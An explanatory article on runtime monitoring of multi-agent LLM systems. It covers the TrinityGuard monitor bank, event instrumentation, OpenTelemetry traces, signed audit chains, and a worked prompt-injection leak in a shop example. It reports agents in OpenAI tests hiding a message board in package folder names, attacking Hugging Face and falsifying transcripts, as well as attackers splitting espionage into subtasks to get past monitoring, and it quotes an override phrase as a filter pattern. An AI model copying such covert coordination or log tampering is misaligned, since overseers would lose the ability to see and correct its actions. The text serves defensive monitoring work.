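# Runtime monitoring of multi-agent LLM systems with monitor agents

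## What does it mean to monitor a multi-agent system while it runs?

Runtime monitoring of a multi-agent LLM system means checking what a group of language-model agents does while the group is working for real users. Separate programs, called monitor agents, read a live record of the group's activity and raise an alert when something breaks a stated safety condition. This complements testing before release, in which developers run prepared attacks against a system and count how often it fails. The reason to monitor live is that agents take actions. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* cites prototypes that book flights and proposals for agents that negotiate contracts or coordinate supply chains, where a failure can cost money or endanger people directly.

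### Agents, tool calls and messages

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines an agent as an LLM that uses tools autonomously in a loop. In each turn, the model reads what has happened so far and either writes a reply or issues a tool call. A tool call is a request to run something outside the model, such as a database search, a payment or a shell command. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

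A multi-agent system consists of several such agents that exchange messages and use tools to complete a task together. Often an orchestrator, also called a lead agent or coordinator, splits the task and assigns the parts to sub-agents. Each sub-agent works in its own context window, the text a model can read at one time, and sends its result back in a message. The orchestrator therefore reads a report of the evidence but usually not the evidence itself. Such systems can be large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

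A much smaller system will serve as the example from here on. An online shop answers its customers with three agents: a coordinator, a database agent that can query the shop's records, and an email agent that can send mail. An ordinary request passes through them like this:

| Step | Event | Route |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | A customer asks where order 4417 is and wants the answer by email | customer → coordinator |
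| s₁ | Message: find the status of order 4417 | coordinator → database agent |
| s₂ | Tool call: query the order table and read the result | database agent → database |
| s₃ | Message: the order left the warehouse on Tuesday | database agent → coordinator |
| s₄ | Message: send this status to the customer | coordinator → email agent |
| s₅ | Tool call: send the email | email agent → mail service |

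*TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2026), which presents a testing and monitoring framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, represents a multi-agent system as M = (A, C, E), where A is the set of agents, C the set of directed channels between them, and E the set of external tools and resources. For the shop, A = {a₁, a₂, a₃}, where a₁ is the coordinator, a₂ the database agent and a₃ the email agent. The channels are C = {(a₁, a₂), (a₂, a₁), (a₁, a₃), (a₃, a₁)}. Two agents that write to each other need two channels, one in each direction. The database agent cannot write directly to the email agent because C does not include (a₂, a₃). E contains the database and the mail service.

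Each run of the system produces a trace τ = (s₀, …, s_T), where state s_t records all agents' messages, tool calls and observable internal states at step t. The table above is a trace with T = 5.

C describes the channels that the designers intended, but agents can also communicate through E. Martin's thousand agents claimed tasks and left notes for each other in a shared database. Anderson's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes an unintended case in which OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation used filenames inside a package manager as a hidden message board.

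### Why checking each agent alone is not enough

Suppose a stranger places an order with the shop and writes an instruction into the free-text delivery note. At s₂ the database agent reads the note along with the order and follows the instruction, fetching the home addresses of all customers. At s₃ it passes the list to the coordinator and asks it to forward the list. The coordinator complies at s₄, and at s₅ the email agent sends the list to the stranger. The database agent cannot send email, and the email agent cannot access the database. Viewed alone, the email agent has done its job, since it carried out a request from its coordinator.

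In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a test system very close to this one, with an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends email notifications. They added access control so that the database agent could reach the private table only on behalf of a privileged user. An attacker without that privilege planted a malicious instruction in public data, and it took effect when a privileged user asked a harmless question that involved that data. They ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, and every model except Claude Sonnet 4 leaked the private data under at least one of the attacks. The trials used prepared attacks, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the result shows that this route exists but is weak evidence of how often it would work today.

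There is also a mathematical reason why safe agents can form an unsafe system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, may reach it once they combine their capabilities. The smallest case needs three capabilities. In the shop, let u be reading customer records, v sending mail to outsiders, and f the forbidden one, sending customer records to outsiders. Suppose the capabilities are drawn as points in a graph, with an arrow from one to another wherever having the first is enough to obtain the second. With only such arrows, combining agents would let them reach nothing new, because every path starts from a single capability and any agent holding that capability could follow the path alone. The leak needs both u and v, so the graph needs a joint arrow, or hyperedge, from the set {u, v} to f. The database agent holds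 only u and the email agent holds only v, but together they can reach f. The theorem concerns what the agents could do together and gives no probability that they will. It does mean that certifying each agent as safe does not guarantee that the system is safe.

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) put forged records into a store of files and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, questions that the genuine records answered. When the strong orchestrator model searched the store itself, it adopted the forged answer in 1 of 180 runs. When it had to delegate the search to a cheaper, weaker model, it adopted the forged answer in 75 of 180. With a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator, the count was 0 of 180, so delegation alone was not the cause. The failures occurred partly because the weaker sub-agent often left a warning sign out of its report. The forgeries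 lacked a provenance line that every genuine record carried. The orchestrator pointed this out in all 180 runs in which it opened the files itself, but the weaker sub-agent's report mentioned it in only 96 of 180.

Testing the sub-agent alone would have given some warning of this, since it adopted the forged answer in 136 of 180 runs when it worked by itself. But the test would not have identified all the failures, because 18 of the system's 75 errors were on questions that the sub-agent had answered correctly alone. The attack did not carry over to a code repository, where a single search command is enough to check a claim.

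Attackers have already exploited the gap in practice. Anderson describes how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude break a cyber espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then gave these to separate Claude sub-agents. This got the work past Anthropic's monitoring. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together in their intended configuration over many rounds of interaction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks deployers to test for behaviour that emerges between agents, even when each agent has passed its own evaluation.

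### Three levels of risk

Wang and colleagues sort 20 risks into three levels by how much of the system an observer needs to see. Eight are single-agent risks, which show up in one agent's inputs and outputs. Six are communication risks, which require a view of two or more agents and the messages between them. The other six are system-level risks, which require the whole trace.

Prompt injection and hallucination both occur at the single-agent level. In prompt injection, text from an untrusted source overrides an agent's instructions, as the delivery note did to the database agent. The database agent would be hallucinating if it found no row for order 4417 and invented a delivery date. Excessive agency means that an agent goes beyond its assigned task. For example, an email agent might send a reply when the coordinator asked only for a draft, which is excessive agency even if the reply is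 correct.

At the communication level, malicious propagation occurs when a compromised agent puts harmful instructions into its outgoing messages, as happened at s₃ in the attack. In identity spoofing, someone forges the sender of a message, so that the email agent, for example, acts on an order the coordinator never gave. Goal drift is harder to see because no single message has to be false. A customer asks whether they can return a jacket, the coordinator requests "the return status of the order", and the email agent confirms a return the customer never started. A monitor can detect the error only by comparing the last step with the first.

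Cascading failure is a system-level risk. If the database goes down and the database agent reports an empty result, the coordinator may conclude that the order does not exist, and the email agent may tell several hundred customers so before anyone notices. In group hallucination, an error spreads in a similar way without any technical fault. The database agent guesses a date, the coordinator repeats it as confirmed, and their agreement looks like corroboration. Volume alone can also be a problem, even when a monitor would have no reason to flag any single request. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents sharing a job queue of limited capacity submitted 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117.

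The levels overlap in practice. The leak of the address list begins as a prompt injection, spreads as a malicious propagation and ends in a result that no agent could have produced alone, so three monitors might each report part of it. Wang and colleagues leave tracing such a chain back to its origin for future work. One of their system-level risks, insufficient monitoring, differs from the others because it describes missing logs and audit trails rather than a particular event in a trace. The count of 20 depends on how finely one divides the field. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, count 193 threats in nine categories, from a list that they drafted with generative AI and an expert reviewed.

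### Predicates, judges and alerts

A monitor agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that checks the event stream for one kind of risk. The event stream is the time-ordered, typed record of queries, messages, tool calls and state changes that the system delivers while it runs. At step t, a monitor can use only the trace so far, s₀ to s_t.

The monitor checks a safety predicate, a condition on an event, a state or a trace that is either true or false and whose violation counts as unsafe. For the shop, one predicate φ could be "every email that contains a customer's personal data goes only to that customer." A trace violates φ if φ(s_t) is false at any step t. φ holds at every step of the ordinary run but fails at s₅ in the attack.

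Code can check exactly whether two email addresses match, but not whether a paragraph contains personal data. Monitors therefore often leave that decision to a judge, a language-model call that receives the predicate as a written policy together with the relevant events and returns a verdict. The verdict is only an estimate of φ. A judge may miss a violation because the addresses are inside an attachment, or flag a harmless email that quotes the shop's own address. If the judge finds a violation, the monitor issues an alert, a record that identifies the risk, the event and the agent it came from.

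### Detecting and blocking

A monitor can detect a harmful action without preventing it. Network security has long separated these two functions. O'Reilly's *IDS and IPS* explains that an intrusion detection system logs suspicious traffic and alerts staff, while an intrusion prevention system also tries to block it. For agents, whether a monitor can prevent an action depends on when it checks it. Inline monitoring checks an event before it takes effect, so the email at s₅ is held until the judge returns a verdict. Asynchronous monitoring checks the event during or after execution, when the address list may already have been sent and the shop can only warn its customers and repair the database. Redwood Research's *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* likewise explains that a monitor can tolerate considerable delay only if it doesn't have to prevent the misbehaviour it detects.

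Existing systems report problems, block actions, or do both. TrinityGuard mainly reports, and Wang and colleagues list message filtering and the isolation of compromised agents as future extensions. *QuadSentinel* (2025) describes a team of guard agents that allows or denies actions at runtime. Anthropic used both approaches in the Fermat project. Whenever an agent wanted to run a shell command or edit a file, a classifier checked the request first, and a second monitor went through everything the team did offline.

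According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), blocking individually unsafe actions does not ensure that the task as a whole ends safely. If the shop's monitor blocks the email at s₅, the customer still has no answer, and the planted note is still in the database, where the next query can retrieve it.

### Older practices

Most of the vocabulary comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks single executions of a program against a specification. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and returns a verdict. They distinguish online monitoring of a running program from offline monitoring of recordings, and they limit runtime verification to detection, with repair as a separate layer on top. They recommend it for systems whose behaviour depends heavily on their surroundings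 and is hard to analyse in advance, which describes language-model agents well. Intrusion detection contributed the idea of searching activity records for signs of misuse. The timeline in Pearson's *A Historical Perspective* begins with a 1980 report by James P. Anderson on using audit records for this purpose, and in 1986 Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* proposed detecting break-ins from abnormal patterns in those records. In 2007, NIST, the US standards agency, called such systems essential to the security of nearly every organisation (NIST, 2007). The most closely related tools are content filters for chatbots, such as the 2023 toolkit NeMo Guardrails, which *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) cites among earlier work. Guardrails for agents still largely examine one item at a time, inspecting each call or message in isolation according to *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for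 Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026). At s₅, such a filter would have the email and its recipient but no record of what the customer asked for at s₀.

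## Where does the event stream come from, and what is missing from it?

A monitor needs a record of both the request at s₀ and the email at s₅ to compare them. Agents do not produce this record on their own, so developers add code, called instrumentation, that writes an event whenever an agent sends a message, calls a tool or changes state. Monitor agents can judge only what this code captures.

### Hooks, wrappers and logs

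Agents usually send messages to each other through a framework, the software that runs the agents. A hook is a function that the framework calls each time it is about to deliver a message. When the coordinator writes to the database agent at s₁, the hook copies the message, adds the time, sender and receiver, and puts the result on the event stream. Wang and colleagues put this hook in the lowest layer of TrinityGuard, next to the functions that list the agents, route messages and start tasks. To monitor a system built on another framework, a developer has to rewrite only that layer.

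To record tool calls, developers use a wrapper, a function that takes the same arguments as the tool and is called in its place. When the database agent requests a query at s₂, the wrapper writes a tool-call event, runs the query, writes a second event with the returned rows, and passes the rows to the agent. Inline monitoring depends on this order because the monitor has to receive the first event before the query runs.

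Some changes involve neither a message nor a tool call. An agent may start or stop, save something to its memory, or drop old messages from its context window to make room for new ones. The framework logs these as state changes. They can explain errors that would otherwise look arbitrary. For example, if the customer's question has dropped out of the coordinator's context window, the coordinator can no longer check the final answer against it.

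A company that uses agents from several makers also has to reconcile their event formats. Timeplus' *Introducing AgentGuard* describes a commercial product that collects events from three kinds of agent, including Claude Code. A separate converter for each kind translates its events into a common format, so a single detection rule works for all of them. An older version could also hold a risky tool call until someone approved it, but the current version does not.

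### One event in full

In the attack on the shop, the six steps produce ten events, e₀ to e₉. Step s₂ alone accounts for four of them, because the database agent runs two queries (one for the order, one for all the home addresses) and the wrapper writes a call and a result for each. Step s₅ accounts for two, the call that sends the email and the mail service's confirmation. The call looks like this:

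| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event | e₈ |
| Time | 4 December 2026, 10:42:07.310 UTC |
| Run | 4417-a |
| Type | tool call |
| Sender | email agent |
| Receiver | mail service |
| Content | recipient: the stranger's address; body: names and home addresses of all customers |
| Parent event | e₇, the coordinator's message to the email agent |

A monitor uses the type to decide whether the event concerns it, and the run to find other events from the same request. The parent is the event that prompted this one. A monitor that follows parents back from e₈ reaches the coordinator's message (e₇), the database agent's report (e₆), the two events of the second query (e₅ and e₄), and finally e₃, the query result that contained the planted delivery note. From the content alone, it could tell that the email was wrong, but not how the instruction got in.

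The instrumentation should identify a message's sender independently of its text, for example from the connection it arrived on. If the instrumentation copied the name from the text, an agent could falsify the record by forging the name.

### Traces and spans in OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic record is the span, which describes one operation by its name, its start and end times, an identifier, the identifier of its parent span, and further fields called attributes. Spans with the same trace identifier form a tree. For an ordinary request to the shop, leaving out repeated model calls, the tree would look roughly like this:

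```
invoke_agent coordinator
├─ chat
├─ invoke_agent database_agent
│  ├─ chat
│  └─ execute_tool query_orders
└─ invoke_agent email_agent
   ├─ chat
   └─ execute_tool send_email
```

The operation names come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. A chat span records one call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* explains that the model either generates a response or requests a tool call. Span attributes can include the agent's name and ID, the conversation ID, the model and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

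The tree is limited for safety monitoring because it records which operation called which, not how information moved. In the attack, the address list moved from the database agent's branch to the email agent's branch through the coordinator's context window. The tree connects these branches only through their common parent, so the leak and an ordinary request can have trees of nearly the same shape. Unless developers add explicit links between spans, a monitor has to read the content to see that the same list appears in both branches.

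By default, a monitor may have no message content to read, because OpenTelemetry records the chat history and the system instructions (a developer's standing orders to the model) only if someone switches this on. A good reason to leave them out is that a log of every message would be a second store of customers' personal data. Without this content, though, the monitor could see that the email agent had used its mail tool at 10:42, how long the call took and how many tokens the model had used, but not what the email said. It could not evaluate φ, the predicate that a customer's personal data goes only to that customer.

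The conventions also have the status "Development", so names and fields may still change. Existing instrumentation is supposed to keep emitting its current version unless someone opts in to the newest, so two agents in one system may describe the same operation differently. A rule that looks for a field under its new name will then find nothing in events from the agent using the older version, and no error will appear. TrueFoundry, a company that sells infrastructure for AI applications, recommends adopting the conventions while keeping track of versions.

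On October 14, 2026, Anthropic began to offer such records for agents on its own platform, as a public beta. According to *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), developers can send a record of every agent turn, model call and tool use to a monitoring tool of their choice, with latency, token counts and identifiers. This covers both agents that Anthropic hosts and programs that call its models directly. Because the traces follow the OpenTelemetry conventions, a company can view them next to traces from other providers and from its own servers. Anthropic suggests that developers review an agent's traces first and widen its access as it proves reliable. The traces would give the shop most of the fields of e₈ without custom hooks. The shop would still have to obtain the content, and to instrument its database to know what a query did there.

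### Order and cause

Programs normally export a span when its operation ends, so the coordinator's span, which covers the whole request, arrives after the spans of the agents it called. The order of arrival can mislead a monitor more seriously when agents run in parallel on different machines.

Suppose the shop emails an invoice only after the database agent has checked that the person asking for it owns the order. The database agent and the email agent run on separate machines, and each machine sends its events to the monitor in batches.

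| | What happened | What arrived | Verdict from arrival order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check event delayed | check at 10:00:02, email at 10:00:03 | email, then check | violation (a false alarm) |
| Email event delayed | email at 10:00:01, check at 10:00:02 | check, then email | no violation (a miss) |

The monitor could wait a few seconds and sort the events by timestamp, though this would delay alerts. Sorting works only if the machines' clocks are synchronized. If the clock on the email agent's machine is two seconds fast, the premature email is stamped 10:00:03, and the sorted events don't show the violation.

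Even perfectly accurate clocks would not show what caused an event. The check may have finished before the email went out, but with its result still on the way to the email agent, which then sent the invoice on a guess that happened to be right. Parent events are better evidence than times: the email agent had the check's result if that result is among the email's ancestors, and otherwise acted without it.

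For language-model agents, however, even the choice of parent is partly a convention. When the database agent issued its second query in the attack, its context window held both the coordinator's request and the planted note. Instrumentation can record that both were there but not which of them caused the query, so an accurate event record would list both as parents. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for tasks that split into parallel parts. Each message carries a set of references to the messages it depends on, and an auditor uses these to rebuild the graph of the task.

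### Forged and altered records

So far the shop's owner has controlled the hooks. Now suppose that three companies run the three agents, each on its own servers. No one sees all the messages, and each company could edit its own log after something went wrong. Laws and colleagues study such systems, which they call decentralised, where each agent does the part of a task that it can, decides who should do the rest, and passes it on. Their protocol makes the agents build a shared record as they work, and later changes to that record can be detected.

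It relies on two standard tools from cryptography. A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and finding two texts with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The message at step i is

mᵢ = (ID, tᵢ, i, D, sender, receiver, Q_c, Q_r, P, H(mᵢ₋₁)),

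where ID identifies the task, tᵢ is the time, D the deadline, Q_c the work just completed, Q_r the work that remains, and P the set of agents that the user allows to take part. The last entry is the fingerprint of the previous message. The sender signs H(mᵢ), adds the message and signature to the trace, and sends the whole trace to the next agent.

Suppose the coordinator sends m₁ to the database agent, which sends m₂ to the email agent, and someone later alters m₁. The fingerprint of the altered message no longer matches the one inside m₂. To hide this, the forger would also have to change m₂, but the database agent's signature covers m₂ and only the database agent can sign it again. Deleting or reordering messages breaks the chain in the same way. Laws and colleagues prove that, if the hash function and signatures are secure, an attacker has only a negligible chance of forging a message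 from an honest agent or changing the messages that came before one the agent signed.

A broken link does not always show which agent is at fault. If the email agent rejects a message from the database agent, either the database agent sent a bad message or the email agent is lying about it, and the auditor has to blame both. An agent can also send different versions of the same step to two recipients. The protocol cannot prevent this, but once the auditor has both versions, the signatures on them prove that the agent sent both.

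A message with a valid signature can still be false. The database agent can sign a statement that order 4417 left on Tuesday when it did not. For attacks that follow the protocol, the auditor therefore gives a language model the number of steps, the total time and a summary of each step (the task received, the work done, the result and the work passed on), and asks the model to name the malicious agent.

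The test used teams of four agents and 20 puzzles in which each agent held only some of the facts needed for the answer. Laws and colleagues ran every puzzle five times for each of 13 attacks, with one randomly chosen agent as the attacker. Five attacks were meant to cause a wrong answer, for instance by rewriting the user's task. Four wasted time or money, for example by sending the task around in a loop, and four were meant to extract private information such as another agent's memory. The audited agents and the auditor all used GPT-6.1 Sol.

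The agents blamed by the auditor included the real attacker in 98% of cases on average. In four of the attacks, the agents detected the tampering during the task through cryptographic checks, but these checks always implicated two agents. Laws and colleagues count such a result as 50% precise, which lowers average precision to 83%. For the nine attacks left to the language model, the average was 97%. It did worst, at 83%, when the attacker passed a false intermediate result to the next agent. The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. On seven of the attacks, a prompt adapted from earlier work on finding faulty agents averaged 64%, against 96% for the auditor's own prompt.

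The 98% comes from a test in which the prompt tells the language model that exactly one agent is malicious and requires it to name one even if none stands out. In a run with no attacker, the model would accuse an innocent agent, so the test gives no false positive rate and the 98% is not a detection rate for live traffic. For the nine attacks without a cryptographic violation, the test measures how well the auditor can find a culprit when someone already knows there is one. Laws and colleagues intend the auditor for that situation, in which a user has received a strange answer or an unexpectedly large bill and asks for an audit.

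Creating and checking the cryptographic signatures takes milliseconds, while an undisturbed run took about 45 seconds, nearly all of it spent on model calls. Laws and colleagues call the overhead negligible and recommend that every agent check the whole trace rather than only the latest signature. The language-model audit takes a further 3.3 seconds on average, but it happens only on request and after the run has ended.

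Their security proofs also assume that malicious agents do not work together. Two dishonest agents could agree on a false account before either signed anything, and the messages they used to do so would never enter the trace.

### Communication outside the logged channels

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a host of AI models and datasets, during tests of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in the main test isolated from one another, so the set of channels C was empty. But E contained a service that all the agents could fetch software packages from. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents built their hidden message board in this service, first by leaving files there and later by writing messages into folder names.

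*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A hook on messages between agents would have recorded none of these exchanges. A wrapper around the package service would have recorded every request, but only as a tool call to the service, with no sign that another agent would read the folder name. The investigators had to reconstruct when messages appeared.

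Anderson notes that OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring systems for these tests. According to OpenAI, it deliberately ran the tests without the safety classifiers it uses for customers, in order to measure what the models could do at full strength, and the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run" on the tests. The case therefore shows a gap in what OpenAI recorded and watched, but provides little evidence of how well a monitor agent would have recognised the coordination.

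Conventional security monitoring was still running, however, and raised alerts, so part of the problem was how people responded to them. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on June 27, which responders traced to agents using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also covers this decision. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the people leading the response had not understood its importance, and agents had built a new one by July 8.

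OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is based on recorded activity, not live monitoring, and OpenAI had improved its monitoring of these kinds of behaviour with hindsight. It is still plausible, because the agents were often explicit in their reasoning. On finding the board, one wrote, "There is a shared message board … We've found other agents!", which is much easier to interpret than a folder name.

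The agents also tried to falsify their own records. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and they developed ways to make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders receive. These accounts are compatible only if the monitors read a different record from the transcripts that the investigators examined. Either way, a wrapper is unreliable if it runs inside an environment the agent can modify, and signing its output would only certify the false entry. A log kept by the server that receives the request is harder for the agent to tamper with.

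Anderson describes a similar case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which instances of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. A monitor that groups events by run would have put the instance that wrote a message and the instance that read it into different traces. One remedy is to treat anything an agent writes to a shared resource as a message to whoever reads it later, and to record the write as a parent of the read. The shop could do this for its own database, but on a public website it would see only its own agents' requests. In a busy system, most of the added links would connect agents that had merely used the same file.

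OpenAI has responded by recording more kinds of evidence. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also adding sensors to the machines that run the agents, along with a common baseline of network and access logs that it intends to apply to all its research environments.

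## How does a bank of monitor agents turn events into alerts?

TrinityGuard uses a bank of monitor agents, one for each of its 20 risks, to flag unsafe behavior in the event stream, which only records what the agents did. The monitors read the stream in parallel and put their alerts into a shared store. Wang and colleagues describe the design in their paper. Their code is in the GitHub repository AI45Lab/TrinityGuard, and the README there explains how to configure the monitors.

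### Three layers

The lowest layer contains the message hook and the other functions that connect TrinityGuard to the framework running the agents.

The middle layer, or intermediary, turns what it observes into typed events that have the same form whichever framework the agents use. A monitor for prompt injection therefore needs no code specific to the shop's framework. The intermediary also has separate functions for testing before release, which let a developer forge messages between agents, put false content into an agent's memory or register a malicious tool.

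The top layer holds the safety logic. Each risk has a test module and a monitor agent, and both use a judge to reach a verdict. A shared component called the judge factory creates the judges. According to the README by Wang and colleagues, a developer requests a judge by naming a risk, and the factory loads the policy prompt for that risk. The judge then receives content, with any available context, and returns whether it found a risk and why. A fallback checks for fixed text patterns. It could catch a delivery note that contains "ignore all previous instructions", but would probably miss one that politely asks for an address list.

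The shared factory makes the system easy to extend, because a new risk needs a policy prompt and a monitor but no new judging code. It also means that one weakness can affect every monitor, because by default a single configuration file sets the language model for all the monitors and judges. If that model handles Dutch poorly, every monitor may miss an instruction hidden in a Dutch delivery note. Developers can register a different type of judge for a particular risk, such as one that calls a specialised service.

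### From the customer's question to the alerts

The table uses three of the 20 monitors to show how the bank would handle the address-list attack on the shop. It gives the earliest event at which each has enough evidence for an alert.

| Event | What happens | Monitor that can raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| e₀ | A user asks where order 4417 is | |
| e₁ | The coordinator asks the database agent for the status of order 4417 | |
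| e₂, e₃ | The database agent queries the order and receives a record containing the planted note | |
| e₄, e₅ | The database agent queries all home addresses and receives them | Prompt injection, at e₄ |
| e₆ | The database agent sends the list to the coordinator and asks it to forward the list | Malicious propagation |
| e₇ | The coordinator tells the email agent to send the list | |
| e₈, e₉ | The email agent sends the list and the mail service confirms | Sensitive disclosure, at e₈ |

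All three monitors receive the whole stream, but their judges need different parts of it and different questions. The shop might write the questions like this:

- **Prompt injection.** Did the agent follow an instruction that it found in data? The judge needs e₁, e₃ and e₄, which show that the coordinator asked about one order, the note asked for every address, and the agent fetched every address.
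- **Malicious propagation.** Does this message pass on a harmful instruction that was not part of the task? The judge needs e₁ and e₆, since the coordinator asked for a delivery status and got back a request to mail out a customer list.
- **Sensitive disclosure.** Does this email contain personal data about anyone other than its recipient? This is the predicate φ, and the judge can answer from e₈ alone if it knows which customer the address belongs to.

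The first two monitors need to store earlier events. In Wang and colleagues' template for new monitors, a monitor receives one log entry at a time and returns either an alert or nothing. A monitor built this way can compare e₄ with e₁ and e₃ only if its developer has written code to store them. Without that code, its judge would receive only a query for customer addresses, which could be a legitimate part of some other task.

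An alert in the template has five fields: a severity, a risk type, a message, the evidence, and a recommended action. The source of each alert appears in the log that TrinityGuard compiles for its reports. For the attack, the three alerts could look like this:

| | Prompt injection | Malicious propagation | Sensitive disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | warning | warning | critical |
| Message | Agent fetched all addresses after reading a delivery note | Reply to a status request asks for a customer list to be mailed | Email sends all customers' addresses to one person |
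| Evidence | e₁, e₃, e₄ | e₁, e₆ | e₈ |
| Source | database agent | database agent | email agent |
| Recommended action | pause the run and inspect order 4417 | stop the coordinator from forwarding the list | warn the customers and remove the note |

The third alert names the email agent, although the leak did not start there. The source field shows where a violation appeared, which may be several steps away from its cause.

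All three alerts go into the shared store. At the end, Wang and colleagues' TrinityGuard produces a report with the full trace, a chronological log of the alerts and a summary of the risks. Because the monitors work in parallel, the alerts may not arrive in the order of the events that triggered them. If the injection judge is slow, the alert about the leak could appear before the alert about the injection that caused it. Sorting the alerts by when their events occurred would restore the order.

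A person reading the store should also be able to see that the three alerts belong to one attack. The shop could group alerts from the same run whenever the event behind one is an ancestor of the event behind another. That would work here, because e₄ is an ancestor of e₆, which is an ancestor of e₈. Grouping by run alone would be simpler, but in a long run it could combine two unrelated problems.

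TrinityGuard's README does not make clear how much evidence the system requires before it raises an alert. The example configuration sets an "alert threshold" of 3, which could be a number of violations, a severity level or something else. A developer who wants an alert for a single leaked address list would need to test whether one violation is enough.

### Choosing which monitors run

TrinityGuard has three modes for choosing which monitors are active. In manual mode, the developer lists them. The shop's agents cannot run code, so its developers might leave out the monitor for unauthorised code execution. They would have to remember to add it if they later gave an agent a tool for running scripts.

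Wang and colleagues note that the current implementation of the second mode activates every available monitor, although the mode's name in the code, AUTO_LLM, suggests that a language model chooses among them.

In the progressive mode, a global monitor, by default a language model, reads a summary of recent events and switches the specialised monitors on and off. For instance, it can switch on the hallucination monitor when agents start answering factual questions and switch it off when they return to routine database work. This is meant to save computation, since most specialised monitors have nothing to find most of the time.

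In the documentation's example, the system collects a window of 10 steps before the global monitor makes a decision. The summary contains at most 8 events. Two specialists are active from the start, one for sensitive disclosure and one for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules.

Developers can also replace the language model with ordinary code. This code receives the summary and the lists of active and available monitors, and returns which monitors to enable, which to disable, and a reason. In the README's sample, one rule enables the code execution monitor if the recent text contains "python" or "code". The rule also matches these strings inside longer words, so in the shop the word "postcode" would trigger it, though this would only waste some computation.

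Another sample rule could do more damage. It disables every monitor except the one for jailbreaks if agents have received fewer than two messages in the window. The rule treats few messages as a sign of little activity, but an agent copying the shop's customer database one query at a time may receive none, so the rule would switch off the disclosure monitor during the copying. Both rules are only illustrations of the interface.

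### What a specialist misses while it is off

With the example settings, the progressive mode would handle the attack on the shop badly. If each event counts as one step, the global monitor makes its first decision after e₉, when the mail service has already confirmed the email. The prompt injection and malicious propagation monitors would be off for the entire run. Only the disclosure monitor could raise an alert, and e₈ is the first event that would justify one.

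The global monitor might then switch on the prompt injection monitor. That would come too late for this attack but could still help if another query retrieved the planted note.

Even this depends on what the summary contains. It must omit at least two of the ten events, and the README does not specify which. If it keeps the latest eight, it loses the user's question and the coordinator's request, so the global monitor cannot determine that the task was only to look up one order. The sample code also reads a "content preview" of each event. If previews cut off long texts, a delivery note at the end of an order record may not appear in the summary.

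An inactive specialist cannot judge events, and it may lack context when it becomes active again. Suppose the prompt injection monitor starts just after e₃. It sees the query for all addresses at e₄ but has not seen the coordinator's request or the planted note. To judge e₄ correctly, it would have to read the earlier events. Neither the paper nor the README by Wang and colleagues mentions that a newly activated monitor does this, so a developer should assume that it starts with the next event.

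A developer could easily test this by sending a known violation through the stream while the monitor is off, then switching the monitor on and waiting for an alert. If none appears, the developer could add code that passes the stored events of the current run to each monitor as it starts. The monitor would then have its context, but any alert about those events would come late, and the extra reading would reduce the savings.

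*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* presents AgenticRV, an architecture in which every monitor has its own queue and its own filtered view of the event stream. If some events fail to reach a monitor, AgenticRV treats this as a fault and marks the monitor as out of sync, so that it does not silently continue with outdated information about the run. The same label could also apply to a TrinityGuard specialist that has just been turned back on, because it missed the events that occurred while it was off.

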